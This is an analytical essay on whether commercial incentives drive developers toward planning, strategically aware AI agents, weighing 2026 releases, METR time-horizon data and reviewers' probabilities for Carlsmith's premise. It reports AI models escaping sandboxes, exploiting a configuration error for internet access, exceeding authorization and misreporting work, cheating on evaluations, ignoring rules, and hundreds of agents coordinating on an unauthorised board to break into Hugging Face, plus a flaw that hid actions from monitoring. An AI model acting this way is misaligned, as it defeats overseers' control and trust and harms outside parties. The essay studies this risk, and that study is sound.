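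Developers' stated aims in 2026 suggest that they want their models to do longer and harder work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for customers' hardest projects and Sol as one for everyday work, and promises improvements in coding and in operating a computer. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates the launch to 17 November and reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The choice of test shows that OpenAI thinks customers want to buy models that can do such work, but the score is the company's own and doesn't show that customers get them.

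### Adoption, productivity and revenue

In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. "Experimenting" can mean very little, and Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, warn that such figures are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. The number of companies that had moved agents into regular work would be more informative, but even that would not show that the agents paid for themselves.

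If companies kept adopting agents but few reported any effect on earnings, there would be three possible explanations. The companies might be buying agents because of hype, in which case they would stop when the gains failed to arrive. Earnings might also lag behind adoption because large firms take time to reorganise work around a new technology. Or competition could pass the gains on to customers. If every insurer uses agents to process claims more cheaply and premiums fall to match, no insurer earns more, but one that gave up its agents would lose business. The incentive to adopt would then be strong even though it never showed up in profits. Several years of flat earnings would make a delay less likely, but it would still be unclear whether hype or competition was the cause.

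One would expect agents to pay off first in software, but writing more code does not necessarily produce more software. If a hypothetical company used agents to write three times as much code but made only 50% more releases, each release would take twice as much code as before (3 ÷ 1.5).

In that case autonomy would be worth less than the amount of code suggests. Writing code is only one limit on how much software a company releases. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it.

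The effect on the incentives premise depends on what causes the delay. If releases are held up because people have to review the code, companies have a reason to automate the review too, which is the kind of pressure Branwen describes. If there are not enough programs worth writing, faster agents won't help. Even so, the 50% rise in releases in this example would be a gain that a company might think worth paying for.

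Revenue from agents would be a better guide to demand than surveys, but it is hard to separate from chat revenue. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT Work, in its coding tool Codex and through an API. The same ChatGPT subscriptions cover both chat and agents, and developers who pay by the token can use the tokens for either. A rise in total revenue therefore doesn't show how much customers will pay for autonomy.

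At the prices Rojas gives, running an agent is cheap compared with employing a person. Astra costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and Sol costs $2 and $10. If an agent read two million tokens and wrote 100,000 during a job (invented amounts), the job would cost $20 with Astra and $5 with Sol. At such prices, the model's fee will seldom decide whether an agent is worthwhile. The cost of checking the agent's work and fixing its mistakes will usually matter more, as in the table of invented costs above.

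### Liability and responsibility

Kolt shows why those costs are hard to predict. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask permission or whether it may hire other agents. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a person delegates work to someone who knows more about what is being done and may not act as that person would wish. Employers usually deal with it through pay, supervision and the threat of punishment. Kolt doubts these methods will work well for software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale nobody can follow. He also leaves open who should be liable when an agent does harm.

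That uncertainty can restrain or encourage developers. If courts make developers pay, as in the third row of the invented table, they will sell less autonomy or insist on more supervision. If customers or strangers bear the loss, developers have less reason to hold back. Staufer and colleagues describe a market in which responsibility is often split. With a business platform, one company supplies the model, another supplies the software for building agents, the customer decides what the agent may do, and none of them can see the whole system.

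Selling agents has already exposed companies to legal threats and security problems. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Security researchers found that malicious text on a web page could make Comet carry out commands. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. Yet the developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and only four agents had safety documents written specifically for them. Companies could evidently sell these products without publishing such evidence, so by the end of 2025 neither customers nor regulators generally required it.

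### The pauses and the shelved model of 2026

Carlsmith counts the danger of APS systems among the motives for restraint. In response to that danger, a developer might abandon agents in favour of tools, or keep building agents but delay them, restrict them or contain them better. Only abandoning agents would count much against the incentives premise.

In 2026 the two leading developers of agents, OpenAI and Anthropic, each held back work over safety concerns, then released a model within months. According to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*, Anthropic held back its model Mythos in April because it was so good at finding flaws in software. In June it released a version derived from Mythos under tighter restrictions. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources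 to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. People had expected the model to improve especially at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The model's main attraction was greater autonomy, but OpenAI gave up the product, at least for a time, because it could not trust the model to work unsupervised.

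A second training pause began in the same month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline training environments and a campaign in which its strongest models tried to break out of them. The models found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it repaired before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.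 OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every flaw that affected its product safeguards, but on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, they said they had not verified the fixes.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 and two to seven weeks after the planned October release. It was another model for long professional tasks, and OpenAI rated it more dangerous than earlier models in some respects. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), both new models reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, and Astra was its first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports OpenAI's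 warning that these measures may hinder some legitimate security research, so the company accepted that the product would be less useful to some customers.

Fear of harm changed the timing of these models, the conditions of their release and the security around their training, but there is little sign that it led either company to build tools instead of agents. The training pauses are weak evidence on this question, because the same models power chatbots and agents and a pause holds back both. The shelved release is better evidence, and OpenAI replaced that model with another one suited to agents.

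Competition may help to explain the speed. Bloomberg points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both said it would make sense to pace development, and that they are fighting over the same business customers. It also notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Carlsmith lists keeping up with competitors among the motives that lead developers to deploy risky systems, along with profit, prestige and the hope of solving social problems. The timing fits that account but doesn't prove it, since OpenAI may simply have released the model when it was ready.

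It is also doubtful that shelving GPT-6.1 was a commercial sacrifice. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product. Carlsmith gives the example of house-cleaning robots. If developers can't stop the robots from killing people's cats, we should expect companies to struggle to sell them, and therefore few cats to be killed. Such incentives push developers to build agents that obey instructions.

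He worries more about a system that behaves well in every test but is still dangerous. He imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees, far cleverer than people, that scientists keep in a laboratory and reward with food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections and make fortunes for whoever employs them. When a pandemic comes, it will be hard to leave them in the laboratory, even for people who suspect they would take power if they could. The events of 2026 don't show how companies would behave with such a system, because the models' faults were visible before release.

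Sceptics can reply that the incidents were too small to show how strongly danger can deter companies from building autonomous agents. A disaster that killed people might lead governments to ban the agents or customers to refuse them. A few months of evidence from two companies cannot rule that out. Carlsmith's example of a costly safety failure is the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Boeing responded by making the aircraft safer and stayed in the aircraft business.

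### Paying for autonomy and paying for strategic awareness

Most of this evidence concerns autonomy in bounded tasks. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented, developers advertised 12 for researching and synthesizing information, 11 for automating business processes, and seven for operating a browser or other interface, for example to fill in forms or make bookings. An agent can do most of this work with a model of documents, databases and web pages. It has to plan, but it gains little from understanding what would happen if it acquired more computing power or resisted being switched off. Agents on business platforms also tend to have a narrower range of actions, which suggests that their makers see broad powers as a drawback.

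Direct demand for strategic awareness is easier to find in more ambitious uses. Kolt mentions agents that negotiate health insurance or manage a whole sales operation. The imaginary agent with $100,000 to invest would do better if it understood what its suppliers and rivals wanted, what the website's owners could do to it and how more capital would give it more options. Carlsmith expects similar demand wherever people want AI to help them pursue business, military or political goals.

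AI research may be the clearest case of commercial work that calls for strategic awareness. An agent that helps develop new models must routinely work out what more computing power would do for them, and Carlsmith's test of strategic awareness involves nearly the same question about the system itself. OpenAI rates Astra highly for AI research and is also a likely customer for that work.

For ordinary products, the main pressure towards strategic awareness comes from how companies build them. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in the index relied on three families of general-purpose models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. An agent that books restaurant tables may therefore run on a model trained on a great deal of text about politics, corporate takeovers and computer security. The customer didn't ask for that knowledge and pays nothing extra for it, but removing it would cost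 the developer money. The knowledge plays the same role as the flammable wood in Carlsmith's example. Having it does not make the booking agent strategically aware, because a system must also use such knowledge in its plans.

Even the demand for obedient agents may push developers towards building strategically aware AI. To stay within its authorisation, an agent has to represent who may permit what, which actions would exceed its powers and whether somebody would object. These are facts about power among people, and a developer who trains a model to respect them also trains it to take them into account when it plans.

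Companies have a less direct commercial reason to build strategic awareness than to build autonomy, and that reason could weaken even as autonomy spreads. If narrow models without broad knowledge of people and institutions could do most professional work as well as general models, at a similar price, companies could deploy agents that plan throughout the economy and still have little reason to build APS systems. After 2026, such models would give sceptics a better reason to doubt the incentives premise than a prediction that businesses will give up agents.

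## How far the agents built since 2024 fit the definitions

There is good evidence that today's commercial agents can plan, at least within bounded tasks. It is less clear whether they outperform the best people at anything that brings power. The clearest signs that they use strategic knowledge come from how they have responded to being tested.

### Surpassing the best people

To have advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense, a system must outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power today. If researchers choose the problem, throw out the system's bad ideas and check the good ones, the people and the system together may surpass everyone else, even though the system would make no progress alone. A sceptic can therefore ask that a system get better results than the best people with almost no human help.

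AI has had better results in mathematics. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* mentions that AI recently helped settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years, so AI contributed something that the best people had not managed without it. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) But it is unclear from the word "helped" how much of the work people did, and a proof seldom gives anyone much power directly.

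Hacking brings power more directly. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models at its "critical" level for cybersecurity. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person appears to have directed the attack, so the agents evidently needed little help. It is less certain whether they are better than the best human hackers, because neither a danger rating nor one successful break-in shows how they compare.

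The most detailed figures concern AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correction.

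Part of this improvement may not come from better agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. If researchers have learned not to delegate tasks the agents are bound to fail, the success rate will rise even if the agents haven't improved.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models came from. Infobae reports that the pretraining researchers credited people with all of the ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with the coding tool Codex, and one said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. In another survey, 27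 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The agents may therefore already be more useful than an ordinary colleague, but that is a much lower standard than matching the best people in the field.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is very uncertain. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance and that fully autonomous contributions mattered less, though there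 were signs that this would soon change. Outsiders can't check these conclusions properly, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

METR has also compared what people and agents achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible. METR's very rough estimate is that each 1% gain in speed costs $2,500 of human work. It then let six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR calculated that an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The agent is better value only below that budget.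 Newer models may do better.

METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included research tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

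These results show that AI research still depends heavily on people, but not whether current systems have advanced capability. Carlsmith's definition only requires a system to outperform the best humans at some task that confers power, so a system that surpassed every human at hacking or persuasion would qualify even if it were a mediocre researcher.

### Measuring the length of tasks

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing.

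METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates. It then gives a model tools, runs it in a loop and has it attempt each task six times. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. One can write the curve like this:

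chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals H, that chance is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%.

The horizon is much shorter if we demand more reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These values imply that k is about 0.58. Extending the same curve gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes. This extrapolation may be badly wrong, since METR says measuring very high reliability would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

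The 50% horizon has grown quickly. The first four values in the table are the rounded figures from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
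| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last two values are very imprecise because there are too few hard tasks. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, lies entirely within that range, so these two results alone do not show that Mythos can handle longer tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR had already called the set of tasks nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), meaning that the best models could do most of it.

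The November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Both doubling times are shorter than the roughly seven months that the original paper found for the period since 2019.

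Progress has also surprised people who follow it closely. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance of exceeding about 40. If the reported horizon of a working week is right, it is already near the top of her range.

### From long tasks to planning

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks and is only indirect evidence of planning. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for 16 hours. METR explains that agents are faster partly because they can often write in one go the code that a person would develop by trial and error. Some of their success at long tasks may therefore come from already knowing how to write the program, with little need to plan.

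Other features of the tasks do suggest planning. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent that succeeds at this has to keep pursuing its goal and change its approach as it learns more.

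The results also help test the claim that language-model agents are too unstable to count as agents. Perrier and Bennett stress that a model can respond differently to the same prompt, and that its goal may lose influence as more text accumulates. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its success varied from run to run only on the remaining tasks, although chance may also have changed how it went about the others.

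Critics have other objections to the horizon. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and leaves out reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a program scores them, the agent does not have to deal with other agents, and few tasks limit its resources or penalize its mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences from real work and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

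Evidence from inside AI companies supports the critics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on METR's chart are nearly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Even divided by ten, the estimates are more than three times the OpenAI figure. Naam also finds that the length of task agents could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

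These criticisms are a good reason to doubt that agents will soon replace professionals. They are a weaker reason to doubt that agents plan, because Carlsmith's definition does not require a plan to succeed. A person who fails at half of their week-long projects is still planning. The relevant test is whether an agent's goal still predicts its behaviour when an approach fails.

### Six days of open-ended research

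AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two failures in detail. Researchers led by a team at Princeton found two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not have seen the results in training or looked them up. The papers' authors wrote down their main questions, and the team gave AI agents six days and several thousand dollars' worth of model use and computing time to answer them in papers of their own.

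The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the expert reviewers, then quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. When an AI review tool pointed out many of the weaknesses the experts later found, the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit rules about exploration time, how often to ask for reviews, and paper length.

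Under Carlsmith's "close enough" standard, this still looks like planning. For several days, the agents chose questions, ran experiments and wrote up the results, and someone who knew only their assignment could have predicted most of that. Their worst mistakes came from sticking to a poor approach when they should have gone back and tried something else, whereas the argument from instability would lead us to expect them to drift from one approach to another. Their disregard for the rules fits that argument better, because it suggests that some of their instructions had stopped influencing them.

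The result is weaker evidence about what agents can do now. The study covered only two papers, both experts knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. It also came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On tasks with a clearer target, agents had worked alone for long periods even earlier. 80,000 Hours cites Anthropic's late-2025 claim that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours to build a complete messaging app like Slack. People can see whether an app works, but it is much harder to tell on the second day whether a line of research will succeed.

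Current agents therefore plan in the loose sense, and do so fairly well when they can check their progress. It is much less clear whether they plan in the stricter sense, which involves keeping objectives and adjusting to them over long periods.

### Knowing about power and using the knowledge

An agent that knows about power is strategically aware only if it uses that knowledge in its plans. To tell whether it does, researchers have to look at its behaviour, preferably when it has something to gain.

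Tests of AI systems are one such situation, because the developer or the scoring program has power over the result. A model has evaluation awareness if it can recognise that it is being tested. Researchers could measure this by showing it records of tests and of ordinary use and asking which are which. A high score would show only that the model can tell them apart. To find out whether it acts on that knowledge, researchers would have to give it the same task with and without signs of a test and compare its behaviour. If it behaved more cautiously when it saw the signs, its good behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

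Some models have used what they know about scoring without hiding their behaviour well. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software for running agents. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. Cheating is some evidence about strategic awareness, but it also makes capability harder to measure, because the time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

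The model acted on the fact that a program would judge its work, and it found a way to learn what the program would accept. This goes beyond knowing about tests, but the knowledge is narrow. Understanding how to pass a test is much less than understanding how to take control of the institution that runs it. METR also thinks that the wording of the prompts can influence how often models cheat, so the figures may partly reflect how the test presented the task.

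The break-in at Hugging Face went further, because it affected a real company outside the test. In its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, and less by wanting to steal the answers.

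Investigators can count messages and establish which agents took part, but they have to infer the motive from what the agents wrote and did, and a language model's written reasoning does not always match whatever produced its behaviour. The roughly 500 agents that did not take part may have judged the attack to be wrong, or they may never have had the chance to join.

If METR's reading is right, the incident is a small case of the instrumental reasoning that Carlsmith describes, because the agents treated access to somebody else's computers as a way to find out how the scorer worked. The players in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment had taken control of the ramp in much the same way. But the Hugging Face agents had broad knowledge of computers and organisations, and coordinated with each other in writing.

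That brings them close to strategic awareness where access to computers is concerned. They evidently represented what more access would let them do and used this in their plans. The reported motive is much less informative about whether they considered how to keep that access, how people would respond, or what they could do with it after the test. Carlsmith's definition requires a model of the world good enough to represent such effects. A general-purpose AI model may well have one, but in this incident we see the agents use only part of it.

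### The sceptic's best remaining case

A sceptic can accept all this and still think that today's agents are a poor match for the systems in the risk argument. The agents get their goals from the people who prompt them, and people still supervise them. Their runs end, and each new run starts afresh unless somebody supplies notes from earlier ones. Most importantly, nobody has shown that an agent has a stable long-term aim of its own.

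The research agents at Princeton provide some support for this view. Both stopped hours before the deadline with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although they could check how much was left and the team had encouraged them to use it. A system with a strong drive to acquire resources would probably at least use those it already had. An agent that stops early may simply be bad at managing a budget, but it does not seem to be trying hard to gain power.

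The sceptic's case does not show that these agents fall outside the definitions. Carlsmith allows a planner's objectives to be short-term, to come from someone else and to end when the task does. An agent that takes its goals from its prompt is easier to control, but it is still pursuing a goal. Strategic awareness does not require lasting aims either. An agent could understand what control of a company's servers would allow it to do, use that knowledge for an afternoon and then stop.

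The step from planning to power-seeking differs because it may depend on which goals agents have and how long they keep them. The sceptic's points are stronger here, though some are stronger than others.

The claim that goals come from prompts is true of an agent's main task but not of everything it does to complete that task. When OpenAI gave its agents an evaluation, many of them ended up attacking another company, a method they chose themselves. Training may also have taught them to care about scores in general, in which case part of their goal did not come from the prompt. Carlsmith's concern about unintended power-seeking is largely about means that nobody asked for, so control over the prompt provides only limited reassurance.

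A better argument is that runs end, and a short run leaves an agent little time to benefit from extra power. This protection weakens as companies give agents longer tasks. Communication between agents also weakens it, because a plan can outlast the run in which it began if one agent leaves a message that others read and act on. Hugging Face's attackers had an unauthorised message board that made this possible, whether or not any of their plans lasted that long.

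Researchers still supervise agents, but they give each one less attention. According to Infobae, the average OpenAI researcher in October 2026 ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Someone who spent an eight-hour day only watching these agents would have between ten and eleven minutes for each hour of agent work. Agents have also replaced some of the contact between researchers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that one team stopped holding support sessions staffed by people because agents were doing much of the debugging. Automatic monitoring can make up for some of the lost attention, but only if it catches what a person would have noticed.

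The sceptic's strongest point is that no agent has been shown to have a long-term aim. An agent that cares about nothing beyond a test gains little from keeping power after the test ends. Carlsmith's 2025 conditions reflect this by requiring a system to care about outcomes over a long enough period for power to be useful. However, the evidence is limited because most tests last hours or days and give agents few opportunities to reveal an aim that spans months. To find such an aim, researchers would have to follow the same system through many runs, change its prompts and see whether it kept working towards something that none of the prompts mentioned.

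## The probabilities that reviewers and forecasters gave the incentives premise

Between 2021 and 2023, 32 people besides Carlsmith put a probability on his incentives premise, that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems if they become feasible. Eleven were reviewers who read his draft for Open Philanthropy, and 21 were forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Nineteen of the 32 gave the premise at least 80%, Carlsmith's figure. Many of these people still reached overall risk estimates far below his 5%, so their optimism must have come from other parts of the argument. All 32 answered before companies began selling the agents of 2024 and later.

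### The reviewers

Carlsmith's post *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects twelve public reviews and summarises each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, who include philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, so their median estimate does not measure expert opinion in general.

The credences and totals in the table are the reviewers' own. The last column, calculated from them, shows the premise on which each reviewer's credence differs from Carlsmith's by the largest ratio. The comparison uses ratios because changing one factor changes a product by the same ratio.

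| Reviewer | Incentives premise | Power-seeking total by 2070 | Largest difference from Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 65% | Disempowerment: 95%, against 40% |
| Eli Lifland | 90% | 30% | Disempowerment: 80%, against 40% |
| Christian Tarsney | 80% | 3.5% | Damage above $1 trillion: 40%, against 65% |
| David Wallace | 80% | 2% | Timelines: 10%, against 65% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 80% | 0.5% | Timelines: 25%, against 65% |
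| Ben Garfinkel | 80% | 0.4% | Difficulty of alignment: 15%, against 40% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 12% | Difficulty of alignment: 65%, against 40% |
| Neel Nanda | 50% | 9% | Difficulty of alignment: 70%, against 40% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 50% | 2% | Damage above $1 trillion: 10%, against 65% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | 50% | Below 0.001% | Catastrophe: far below 0.1%, against 95% |
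| David Thorstad | 20% | 0.00002% | Difficulty of alignment: 0.1%, against 40% |

The median probability for the incentives premise is 80%, the same as Carlsmith's figure, and the premise never appears in the last column. The estimates for this premise are also poor predictors of the totals. The four reviewers who agreed with Carlsmith's 80% have totals between 0.4% and 3.5%, while Nanda, who gave strong incentives a probability of at most 50%, has a total of 9%.

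Aschenbrenner accepted the premise but worried little. In his August 2021 review for Open Philanthropy, he gave the incentives premise a probability of 80% but thought APS systems would probably take longer to arrive. He also expected people to correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, because there would be many competing actors, better cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI. The exceptions were if AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He thought even systems that escaped correction would probably have goals only subtly different from the intended ones, and that these goals might be better than human values.

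Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was the twelfth reviewer and gave no figure for incentives. He put 85% on timelines and 95% on a premise like Carlsmith's third, assuming only that APS systems were feasible. The remaining 5% therefore includes any doubt he had about incentives. His overall estimate of the risk was above 77%, and in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he calls Carlsmith's estimate of 5% "much too low".

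### Why some reviewers went low

Thorstad gave the incentives premise 20%, the lowest probability from any reviewer. This is also his largest difference from Carlsmith in percentage points. His overall risk estimate is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, but the incentives premise accounts for only a factor of four. His 0.1% on the difficulty of alignment accounts for a factor of 400, and his 0.5% on disempowerment for a factor of 80.

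His recorded objections fit this pattern. He wanted clearer definitions of Carlsmith's terms, a positive argument for instrumental convergence, and better reasons to believe that people could lose power permanently. The request for definitions bears on incentives because it is hard to judge whether anyone will want a system that is not clearly defined. Thorstad later listed financial and sociopolitical challenges to the incentives premise among several ways of resisting the argument in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

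The recorded objections of the three reviewers at 50% say little about whether planning is useful:

- Nanda, a researcher who studies the internal workings of neural networks, thought Carlsmith's discussion of deployment relied too much on rational weighing of costs and benefits and too little on bias. If he is right, people may deploy dangerous systems even when their incentives to do so are weak.
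- The software engineer thought demand for machine learning might slow down. This is a real reason to doubt that incentives will be strong, but it concerns demand for AI in general, which Carlsmith's premise takes for granted.
- The computer scientist was hesitant about the definition of APS systems and wanted more on the technology that would surround them. Carlsmith's summary also warns that this reviewer may have misread the last premise, so the total below 0.001% deserves little weight.

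Levinstein, who gave 65%, wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and to the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily. Both points again concern what happens once the systems exist.

These summaries cover only the main objections, and a reviewer may have had other reasons for a particular number. Still, nobody in the group is recorded as defending a low figure with the argument from specialised services. Garfinkel, the reviewer who developed that argument most fully, gave the premise 80%.

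### Garfinkel's 80%

Garfinkel's number is surprising given his many doubts about planning and modularity. It is partly explained by his willingness to count a fully automated company as a planner, which means a modular economy would not make the premise false. He also saw why useful AI might end up strategically aware. In his review for Open Philanthropy, he restated Carlsmith's case using the example of an autonomous weapon. A good one must predict how its actions will affect people, including whom they will kill. It may be hard to build a weapon that can predict this but not that killing its overseer would stop the overseer from switching it off.

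He found instrumental convergence least convincing. The report changed his mind most with its discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned. Both topics concern the later premises.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith gave the premise the same probability but used "planning" in different senses. In the discussion below the collected reviews, Garfinkel illustrated the difference with two versions of AlphaGo. The first simulates possible continuations of the game before it moves, and it chooses better moves when it has more time. The second uses the same trained network without search, so it plays the move the network rates highest, and extra time doesn't help. Only the first version plans in Garfinkel's strict sense. The second might plan in Carlsmith's looser sense, by doing something like a search within a single pass through the network, though Garfinkel thought this would require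 a very large number of layers.

Another participant objected that developers can transfer much of the benefit of search into a network without making it enormously larger. If so, a system that fails Garfinkel's strict test could compete with one that passes it. The incentive to build planners would then be weaker on Garfinkel's definition than on Carlsmith's, and the two men would disagree despite both accepting 80%.

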